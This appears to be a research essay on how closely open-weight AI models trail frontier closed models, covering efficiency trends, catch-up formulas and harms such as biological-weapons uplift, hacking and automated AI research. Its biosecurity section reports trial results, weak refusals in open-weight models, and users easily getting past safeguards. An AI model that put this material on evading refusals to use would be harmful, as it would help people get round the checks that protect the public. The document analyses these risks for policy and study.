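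A model that anyone can download can still be too big to run at home. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave K2.6 a score of 54 that month. The best closed model in January scored 51, so K2.6 was less than four months behind on this index. But K2.6 belongs to a series of trillion-parameter models, which are far too big for a gaming card.

| Model, April 2026 | Where it can run | Weights at 4 bits | Score | Behind the frontier |
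|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's servers only | Not public | 60 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | A rented server | About 500 GB | 54 | Less than 4 months |
| Qwen3.6 27B | One gaming card | 15 GB | 46 | At least 5 months |

The five-month lag looks surprisingly short, and it may not last. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects that in about 18 months a 32 GB card will run a model as good as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that was available by June 2026 and matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released that March. If Osman is right, home users will reach the level of GPT-5.4 at the end of 2027 or later, at least 21 months after OpenAI did. This is one practitioner's forecast, but it shows that not everyone who follows home hardware closely expects the lag to stay under a year.

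### Falling running costs and rising hardware prices

Even when a capability is available, it may be too expensive to use much. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast this cost falls. They collected the prices that AI providers charged from April 2024 to late 2025 and worked out what each model cost to run through a benchmark. They then fitted this equation:

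log(price) = a + b × performance + c × time

Performance is the benchmark score, converted to a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The number c is the yearly change in price for models that score equally well. For the models with the best combination of price and score, the price of a given result fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, so a job that cost $10 would cost $1 to $2 a year later.

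The rate of decline varied widely around this average. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of reaching the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of 1.7. The data for a software engineering test included only 21 prices, too few to show whether the price fell at all. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were not the best value, they found that prices fell about half as fast.

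Part of the fall in price came from cheaper chips and competition between providers. To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because many companies can host them, and then removed the effect of falling hardware prices. The remaining fall was a factor of about three a year.

Better methods are the most relevant factor for home users, who gain from them without buying anything. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the score of the best open-weight model the laptop could run rose from 10 to 47 over those two years.

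People who still have to buy a machine face rising prices. AI data centers need a great deal of memory, and supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available capacity, according to the market researcher IDC. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% (Android Authority, December 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). Nvidia and AMD now sell desktop computers designed for running AI at home, and the best versions have 128 GB of memory. Ackerman (2026) warns in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* that coming close to frontier models requires either such specialised hardware or a lot of very expensive memory.

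A 29% price rise could delay the spread, even though it is small compared with the threefold yearly gain from better methods. People benefit from that gain only if their machine has enough memory, and a buyer who settles for 16 GB instead of 32 GB is limited to much smaller models.

Although the price of a given score has fallen, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest models through the same benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and write more before they answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 led its index with 58 points at $10.04 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27. A user who can accept a slightly lower score already pays about an eighth as much.

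### Reasons to think the true lag is longer

Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks the leading Chinese developers do this slightly more than the American ones because they want to be seen as close behind the frontier. He says Chinese companies keep up by buying practice tasks for reinforcement learning at a steep discount, after American companies have paid large sums for the same tasks. This works well for programming, but he expects it to work less well for law, accounting and health care, where good training data is more private.

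He also says that tuning alone does not explain the Chinese models' success. They are strong models that do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests, though they are far behind on a few unusual ones. In daily use, he finds them less reliable with long texts, so users have to restart them more often.

In September Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests with hidden questions or answers, to stop developers from gaming its index. It also dropped GPQA-Diamond, because the best models had nearly mastered it. When it raised the share of hidden material to 60% of the index in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

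This looks like strong evidence of tuning, but the new tests were also harder. The gap was widest on two tests that Artificial Analysis does not describe as private: a revised set of expert exam questions and a set of scientific research tasks. On the research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34%, against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the wider gap is therefore probably a real difference in ability that the easier tests missed. Either way, the older indexes made open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they were.

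Long tasks are another suspected weakness of open-weight models, but the evidence conflicts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of about 4.4 months, close to the general average. It used data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete by how long they take a human. At a given moment, the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight ones could. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on one of the October tests of work in a computer terminal, but it was far behind on the research tasks. The lag seems to depend more on the subject of the work than on its length.

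Companies also finish models well before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. They suppose that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5 after another 175 days, so the lag counted from the end of Mythos's training would be about 289 days. A government that learns about new models while they are still in the laboratory could use that longer period to prepare, while one that learns about them with the public would have 175 days.

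### Reasons to think it is shorter

The best closed models reach their top scores only at settings that few people pay for. Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model, scores 58 at maximum effort but 35 at low effort, where it costs a tenth as much. Two open-weight models available in October scored 32 at maximum effort, which is 26 points below Opus 5.5 at maximum effort but only 3 below it at low effort.

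Epoch AI's estimates for gaming cards assume that the whole model fits in the card's memory. A user can run a larger model by keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory, which makes the answers much slower, or by rounding the weights to fewer than 4 bits, which makes the answers worse. Epoch AI thinks these methods would shorten the lag modestly. They would help most with work where speed hardly matters, such as a program that runs overnight.

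A single ability can also spread earlier than an average over many abilities would suggest. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, although they still prefer Fable for their own work. A person with one narrow purpose doesn't need a model that matches the frontier at everything else.

These corrections are smaller than the ones in the other direction. In late 2026, the best downloadable models seem to be three to six months behind the frontier on standard tests, and further behind on unfamiliar or specialised work. Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, guesses that matching performance in real use takes another 6 to 12 months, but gives little evidence for the number.

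### Are open-weight developers closing their best models?

The lag exists in its present form only because some companies publish the weights of models that cost a great deal to train. Two of the most important of these companies have become more restrictive. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, when the model was 71 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, but did not publish those of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026. Alibaba has kept its largest models closed since at least January 2025. It also kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed in 2026, though it still publishes smaller models such as Qwen3.6 27B.

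The two decisions had different effects. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and three weeks later the public had access to a higher-scoring open-weight model, Moonshot's K2.6. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1, well above any open-weight model of the time. Closed models had first reached that score on February 5. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights when it released the model on April 8, the lag between closed and open-weight models on that date would have been 62 days.

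Other companies have moved the opposite way. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights within the previous six weeks, and that Washington had debated banning them and decided against it. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on December 1. Moonshot has continued to publish its strongest models, though sometimes after a delay. Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3.1 Pro at least eight days before Moonshot released the weights.

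Companies are not generally retreating from open weights, but the shortest lags depend on very few of them. In late October, while the Beijing company Moonshot was still withholding the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable models scored 32 on the new index, compared with Kimi's 46. If Moonshot had decided to keep that model closed, the public would have had only much weaker models to download for at least several more weeks, even with no change in rules or technology.

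## Why do concentration and spread happen at the same time?

OpenAI and Anthropic spend many times more on computing than most companies that publish strong open-weight models, yet the best of those models are only months behind. This is in large part because a dollar of computing buys more AI performance every year, both for the companies with the largest budgets and for everyone else.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) defines compute efficiency as the performance that a given amount of spending buys. It rises because chip makers deliver more operations per dollar and researchers find algorithms that reach the same performance with fewer operations. Training a model to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price fell almost fourfold every year.

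In its simplest form, the model treats efficiency as a multiplier on spending:

effective compute = spending × compute efficiency

More effective compute gives better performance, but the model does not specify how much better.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Rising efficiency lowers the price of any given level of performance, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Efficiency also raises the performance that a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. They imagine a large company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a firm with a moderate budget, and an individual. The large company is the first to train a model with a new ability. The firm does so later and the individual later still, but by then the large company has a better model.

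Without the performance effect, leaders might buy fewer chips as methods improved. Some commentators predicted this in early 2025, after DeepSeek matched Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI argued the opposite, because DeepSeek's main improvements should also work in much larger training runs, which gave leaders a reason to attempt them. Cheaper AI can also do more of the work that companies now pay people for, which raises demand for chips to run it. Spending on AI computing had already grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly, although this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

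Such growth can end. According to the same essay, spending on computers rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000 and then shrank relative to the rest of the economy, even though computers kept getting cheaper. One possible reason is that most buyers already had what they needed. AI spending could level off in the same way if chatbots were close to a finished product, but Epoch AI expected spending to keep growing because AI might eventually replace a large amount of human labour.

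### How long does catching up take?

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, a developer with a fixed budget can calculate when it will be able to train a model as good as the leader's present one:

wait in years = log(leader's spending ÷ follower's spending) ÷ log(yearly growth in efficiency)

Suppose that efficiency triples every year and a small developer spends a hundredth of what the leader spends. To match the leader's current level, the small developer needs a hundredfold gain in efficiency, which takes log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years. If the leader quadruples its spending over the next year and the small developer's spending stays the same, the small developer will be spending 1/400 as much as the leader and will need about 5.5 years to reach the leader's new level. Every further year of quadrupling adds about 1.3 years. The small developer eventually reaches each level the leader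 has reached, but takes longer each time.

These waits differ from the lags that researchers usually measure. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes the time a follower needs to reach today's best model (the forward-looking gap) from the time since the leader was at the follower's present level (the backward-looking gap). The waits above are forward-looking gaps, while published lags of a few months are backward-looking gaps. If the leader in the example had already been quadrupling its spending every year, its effective compute would have grown twelvefold a year. It would then have passed the small developer's present level only 1.9 years ago, even though the small developer needs 4.2 years to reach the leader's.

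Pilz and colleagues start from three assumptions: each developer's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and people can use only the models they train themselves. They then relax all three. Leaders raise their spending, keep their best methods secret and sometimes design their own chips, all of which lengthen the time others take to match their capabilities.

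The 4.2-year wait would apply to a small developer that had to train the model itself. The wait is much shorter for anyone who can use a model someone else trained. Once a company publishes a model's weights, someone with no training budget can have the model the same day. Customers of a closed model can use it even sooner, if its developer lets them.

### How fast leaders' spending is growing

Compute spending can realistically quadruple in a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 18, 2026 estimate that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

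These totals include the cost of serving customers, so spending on training may be growing at a different rate. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, but part of that growth came from cheaper computing. If a dollar buys about 1.4 times as many operations each year, spending on frontier training runs grew around 3.6-fold a year, not far from Anthropic's overall rate.

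The world's AI computing capacity, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, is growing more slowly than Anthropic's, so Anthropic must be taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated in November that world capacity by this measure had grown 2.6-fold over the past year. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, a higher figure because it also counts improvements in memory and in the connections between chips. Leading developers benefit from this growth as well as from larger training runs, since they can run more copies of their models or let each copy work for longer.

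No company's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply of chips forever, and money could run short sooner. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case in August and judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But the largest developers were planning infrastructure that cost far more than their profits. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists a June projection that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If so, further growth will depend increasingly on borrowing and outside investors.

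### How fast does the cost of catching up fall?

The other input to the calculation, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, is much less certain. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, not later stages such as reinforcement learning, where methods have also improved.

More recent data support both this rate and much faster ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the training compute of 809 models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. Improvements shared by the whole field reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year.

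The researchers also looked for the smallest model that could reach a low score, 15% after correcting for lucky guesses. Among major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold between January 2023 and early 2025, or about sixfold a year. With small developers included, it fell close to 8,000-fold, or nearly 60-fold a year. A few unusually efficient models can produce a drop that large, and developers may have tuned some of them to this kind of exam, so the 8,000-fold figure is a poor guide to how much compute it takes to match a frontier model's full range of abilities.

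Better algorithms may also help small developers less than large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023, whereas the earlier study had estimated 22,000-fold. The largest difference came from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It needed about an eighth as much compute as the older design it replaced to reach a modest level of performance, and 1/29 as much to reach a more demanding one.

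*Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for an advantage that grew with scale and found it negligible. The newer evidence is more direct because it comes from controlled experiments instead of a curve fitted to other people's results. But no model in the experiments had more than 29 million parameters, so conclusions about frontier training rely on a very long extrapolation.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example of how scale could matter:

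capability = the smaller of (algorithm quality, compute) × compute

If algorithm quality rises from 10 to 100, a developer with 100 units of compute goes from a capability of 1,000 to 10,000, while a developer with one unit stays at 1. The paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because their employers were scaling up. In that case, more research on small models might produce gains that small developers could use.

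The table applies the catch-up formula to these estimates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Wait with 1/100 of the leader's budget | Wait with 1/400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Upper limit at small scale, 2012–2023 | 11 years | 15 years |
| 3-fold | Usual estimate for pre-training | 4.2 years | 5.5 years |
| 6-fold | Smallest adequate models from major developers | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |
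| 60-fold | The same, with small developers included | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

All four rates leave out cheaper chips. If chips also deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year as the year before, the 4.2 years in the second row become 3.2.

### Distillation, imitation and hiring

Followers can also use the leaders' work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether this could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute, which is roughly what several Chinese and open-weight developers have. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

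Distillation probably helps followers most. The follower asks a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation can require little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. When DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series on R1's answers, the resulting models matched others that had used several orders of magnitude more pre-training compute on a mathematics benchmark. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the saving was only several-fold. The smallest models also retained much less of R1's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on the science questions, while the version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and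 the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

Epoch AI's best guess is that, across a wider range of abilities, distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training, so that figure is an upper limit on the data distillation saved. Developers who distill still need to run their own reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task. Leaders can also keep their best models private, which prevents others from distilling them.

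Imitating a leader's methods is slower, because the follower has to work out what the leader did and then train a new model. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Cloutier and colleagues describe the gap between closed and open models as a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead with a new method and others reverse-engineer it.

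But leaders can copy followers too, most easily when the followers publish their work. Copying also does not seem to remove the need for research, since MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some have gone from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral in France, while many others have left universities for the richest developers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Hiring therefore probably helps the leaders at least as much as the followers.

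A rough calculation suggests that distillation could explain much of why the lag is short. If the leaders' effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a developer with a tenth as much should be about 11 months behind them. If distillation makes its compute go three times as far, the lag falls to about six months. That is close to the measured lags, although threefold is only one reading of "several".

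### The argument that cheap models converge on the best

The growing waits in the catch-up calculation suggest that leaders can stay ahead indefinitely, but *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) reaches a different conclusion from similar inputs. Its "meek" developer always spends $1,000 on training, while the leader starts with the same budget and increases it about 3.6-fold a year. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold.

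They measure performance by loss, a model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls with compute along a curve that flattens:

loss = A × C^−α + L₀

C is effective compute, and L₀ is the loss that remains however large the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. A is set to 1070, α to 0.155 and L₀ to 1.7. Because α is so small, halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes almost 90 times as much compute.

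The next table works through their numbers. The last column applies the catch-up formula to the same two developers.

| Years since their budgets were equal | Leader's spending ÷ meek developer's | Gap in loss | Wait to match the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 0.9 years |
| 3 | 45 | 0.20 | 2.8 years |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 9 years |
| 15 | 195 million | 0.03 | 14 years |

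The gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even as the leader's spending pulls further ahead, but the trailing developer's wait to match the leader keeps growing. The two arguments are the same on who will have more compute and for how long, but differ on whether a lead of many years still matters when the two models' errors are almost the same.

The date of the peak depends heavily on α. With an older estimate of 0.057, it comes after about ten years instead of three.

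A meek user, who only wants to run models, catches up much faster. The price of running a model of a given quality was falling at least ninefold a year, and someone who can afford to run a model ten times larger benefits from roughly a hundred times more training compute. Eventually the meek user can afford to run the best model available, provided that somebody has trained it and lets others use it.

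### Whether a lead keeps its value

Loss is an abstract measure, and few people would pay for a smaller error in predicting text. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* by several of the same authors, therefore examines which measures of performance converge. Any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, converges. A measure without an upper limit converges only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

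A model's lead can vanish on one measure while growing on another. Fogelson and colleagues use data from METR on the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. They assume that this length doubles every seven months at the frontier, and that a developer with a constant budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed. On those assumptions, the leader's model in 2030 could handle tasks that take a person about 320 hours, while the constant-budget developer's model could handle tasks of 8 hours. By 2035, the lengths would be about 120,000 hours and 220 hours.

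Under the same assumptions, the leading model would succeed at 99% of one-hour tasks in 2030, and the cheaper model at 86%. By 2035 the gap would shrink to about one percentage point. A programmer who checks the work every hour would then have little reason to pay for the better model, but a company that wanted to hand over whole projects would see a larger difference every year. These figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

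Pilz and colleagues had allowed for something similar. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task no longer brings a useful advantage. But in a contest, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, being slightly better than the opponent may be worth a great deal. Both are true of chess, where a cheap smartphone can beat any human champion but a stronger program can still beat the phone.

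Convergence also depends on what models learn from. A model can learn only so much by imitating human writing, so it has less left to learn as it improves. Reinforcement learning could make a model more capable than the people who wrote its training data, and *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* says its conclusions are uncertain in that case.

If leaders keep some of their methods secret, or if better algorithms favour large training runs, convergence on a limited measure takes longer, but it still happens as long as the methods available to everyone keep improving. Convergence could take decades, however, so this result gives little guidance for the next few years.

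### Which argument fits recent data?

Compute still matters a great deal at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it accounts for 77% of the best model's performance in the earliest part of their data and 88% in the latest part. Between those periods, the compute used to train the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold. This supports the expectation that leaders have to keep spending to stay ahead. However, the data end in March 2025, and the exact shares depend on one exam and on outside estimates of training compute.

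The lag between open-weight and closed models has stayed at a few months and shows no clear sign of shrinking. This is weak evidence against convergence, because Moonshot and DeepSeek have been raising their budgets, as closed developers have. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute between leading American and Chinese models has grown, but not dramatically, and guesses that the gap in total compute has hardly changed.

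The Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale used to calculate many of these lags, also has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues note that such scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. A developer that always has a tenth of the leader's compute should therefore stay about the same number of points behind, and the gap has in fact changed little.

Results on individual tests match what Fogelson and colleagues would expect. Cheap models catch up on a fixed set of questions, and testers then replace the questions with harder ones. Open-weight models, for example, had drawn close to the leaders on Artificial Analysis' older tests but fell further behind when the firm introduced harder tests.

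Better models would presumably still be worth paying for, because current ones seem to fall short at some paid work. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, even though their models are only months behind. Some of that difference probably reflects lower prices and customers' reluctance to rely on Chinese suppliers, so it does not show how much a lead alone is worth.

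For now, the model of Pilz and colleagues better describes the frontier, while the meek models argument better describes what happens to an ability once the frontier has moved past it. A shortage of computing could widen this split. Epoch AI expects demand for AI agents to raise the price of the best models, and ordinary users to move to smaller ones that soon match today's frontier.

Either trend could continue without the other. If leaders stopped increasing their budgets, the small developer in the first example would still need 4.2 years to match them, but the wait would no longer grow, and today's abilities would keep getting cheaper. The gap could also widen without any change in relative budgets if leaders used their best models to speed up their own research and kept the results secret. Epoch AI thinks this effect is small so far but will probably grow in the next few years. If the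 resulting methods work best at large scale, leaders will need even more computing to benefit fully, and small developers will gain little even if the methods leak.

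## Which harms need the best model, and which need only a good enough one?

Officials who watch large clusters can see where new AI abilities are likely to appear, but they lose track of older ones as those require less computing power. How much this matters depends on the harm, because some harms require only a good enough model, while others require one that is better than the other side's or is run on a huge number of chips.

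A fixed-level harm becomes possible once a model reaches a certain ability, and remains possible however good later models are. Help with making a biological weapon is the usual example. A relative harm depends on the gap between two sides' models. A hacker with last year's model can do less damage once defenders have used a newer one to find and repair the flaws the hacker would have exploited. A scale harm depends on how much computing someone uses to run a model. A hundred thousand AI agents helping with research might change how fast AI itself improves, while a single agent would change little.

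The table separates defenders from rival states, although both cases turn on a relative advantage, because watching clusters serves a different purpose in each.

| What the harm depends on | Example | Does watching large clusters help? | For how long? | Which layer matters most? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed level of ability | Help with biological weapons | Yes, before the ability reaches open-weight models; hardly at all for small biological models | Months | Workload, including what the new model can do |
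| An advantage over defenders | Hacking | Indirectly, by giving defenders a warning | A few months for each new ability | Workload, including what the new model can do |
| Scale | Automated AI research, very large fleets of agents | Yes | As long as the work needs many chips under one owner's control | Workload of a known developer |
| A lead over another state | Military and economic rivalry | Yes, if the aim is to deny chips | As long as the rival is short of chips | Customer |

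### Biology and the fixed level

Biology fits the fixed-level pattern because a stronger model may not be able to counter the harm done with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a somewhat weaker model. By the time an individual can reproduce an ability that a large company had earlier, the company is far ahead, but the ability is still just as dangerous.

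It is uncertain whether current models have reached such a level. The most direct evidence comes from trials that compare people with and without AI help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

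Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but this difference could be chance. The AI group also tended to get further before failing. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

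This result is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the success rates are little evidence of whether a novice could complete a whole project. Many participants made limited use of the models. Four in ten never uploaded a picture to one, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

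AI made much more difference in work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, which raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On questions about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41%, novices without it scored 10%, and experts without it scored 31%. About 90% of the novices with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards.

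Both trials used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. Besides knowledge, the laboratory novices lacked manual skill and the judgement to notice when an experiment was going wrong.

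The models' help with digital work seems to have grown. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies with human participants. Two from 2024, a randomized exercise and a test of Claude 3 with 30 experts, found no significant benefit. A later trial found that Claude Opus 4 raised scores about 2.5-fold. These studies measured different things, and several were tiny, so they don't give a reliable growth rate.

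**A planning trial with newer models.** Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test the company ran before publishing Beam's weights. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi user's score of 56 accounted for most of the Kimi average.

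The trial had no group without AI, so it can't establish Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. The single high score deserves more attention than the median of zero, because an attack needs only one person to succeed. Ten people per model are far too few to tell whether the high scorer was lucky, unusually able or better at questioning the model. Nobody tried the plan in a laboratory, so the score of 56 doesn't mean it would have worked.

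### What open-weight models already know

Reflection AI also gave Beam and 12 other open-weight models 100 questions on practical laboratory work with human pathogens. To get a question right, a model had to choose every correct statement and no incorrect ones. All 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, passing the 31% mark, which is above the median for experts answering questions in their own fields. Beam scored highest by a fraction of a point. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the leading closed models of mid-2025 averaged 41% on this test, although the questions may have changed since.

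One of the 13 was DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that a programmer compressed to run on a laptop. The compressed copy may do worse than the full model that Reflection AI tested. Even so, knowledge that would impress a specialist is now available on hardware that no cluster register would include. If that knowledge were enough to make a weapon, monitoring clusters would already have failed as a safeguard against this harm. The physical work is probably what still stops most people.

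Most of these models also fail to refuse most high-risk biology requests. On a set of 398 such requests, Beam refused about 65%, and ten of the other models each refused fewer than 36%. Refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model, because a user can retrain it to stop refusing.

Reflection AI judges a release by whether it adds risk beyond comparable open-weight models. This is reasonable for any one release, since withholding Beam would not remove Kimi K3 from anyone's computer. But if every developer compares its model only with the last few, the risk from open-weight models can reach a dangerous level through releases that each add only a little.

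Small, specialised biological models could escape cluster oversight from the start. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein predictor, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from about the same time, took roughly a thousand times as much. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, one H100 could do 10²⁰ operations in under three days. That amount of compute is a thousandth of even the special threshold for biological models in the revoked 2023 order.

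The AlphaFold figure dates from 2020, and newer biological models are probably larger. AlphaFold is also a tool for legitimate research, and predicting the shape of a protein is very different from making a weapon. The figure shows only that a useful biological model can be trained without a large cluster. Such models may be limited by specialised data or expertise, which governments cannot measure by counting chips.

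For general models, watching large training runs can still give officials time to act before a new biological ability spreads. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval between a large developer discovering an ability and that ability becoming widely available a "critical period". They argue that oversight of large developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Judging by general tests, a downloadable model catches up in about three to six months. To use that time, officials have to learn what the new model can do, which they can't determine from a data center's address or its tenant's name.

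### When defenders can stay ahead

The spread of an old ability matters less if defenders can improve as fast as attackers. Hacking is the main example, since the same model can find a flaw for an attacker to exploit or for a defender to fix. The danger is greatest just after a new ability appears, and falls as defenders start using it too.

Large developers usually have a new ability first, so they can give defenders a head start. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these developers could sell tools that detect attacks by weaker models, or use their best models to spot disinformation. Monitoring large clusters helps here mainly because governments can learn which developers to ask. It does little to catch the attackers, who may be using a downloaded model on a single server.

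The head start lasts only as long as the capability lag, but each new generation of models renews it. It could shrink in fields where AI approaches a performance ceiling and cheap models catch up. Even then, defenders with more chips could run more copies of a model and search more software for flaws than an attacker. Once AI reaches the ceiling, much depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence. Pilz and colleagues cite a review of military cases in which the balance between attack and defence varied widely, with missiles probably favouring the attacker.

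A head start is also useless to a defender who doesn't act on it. A hospital that takes a year to install a security patch is exposed for months after the attack tool becomes public, even if the developer warned everyone on the first day.

### Automated research, agent fleets and loss of control

Using AI to speed up AI research takes more than a good model. A company also needs chips to run many copies of the model, and more chips to test the ideas those copies produce.

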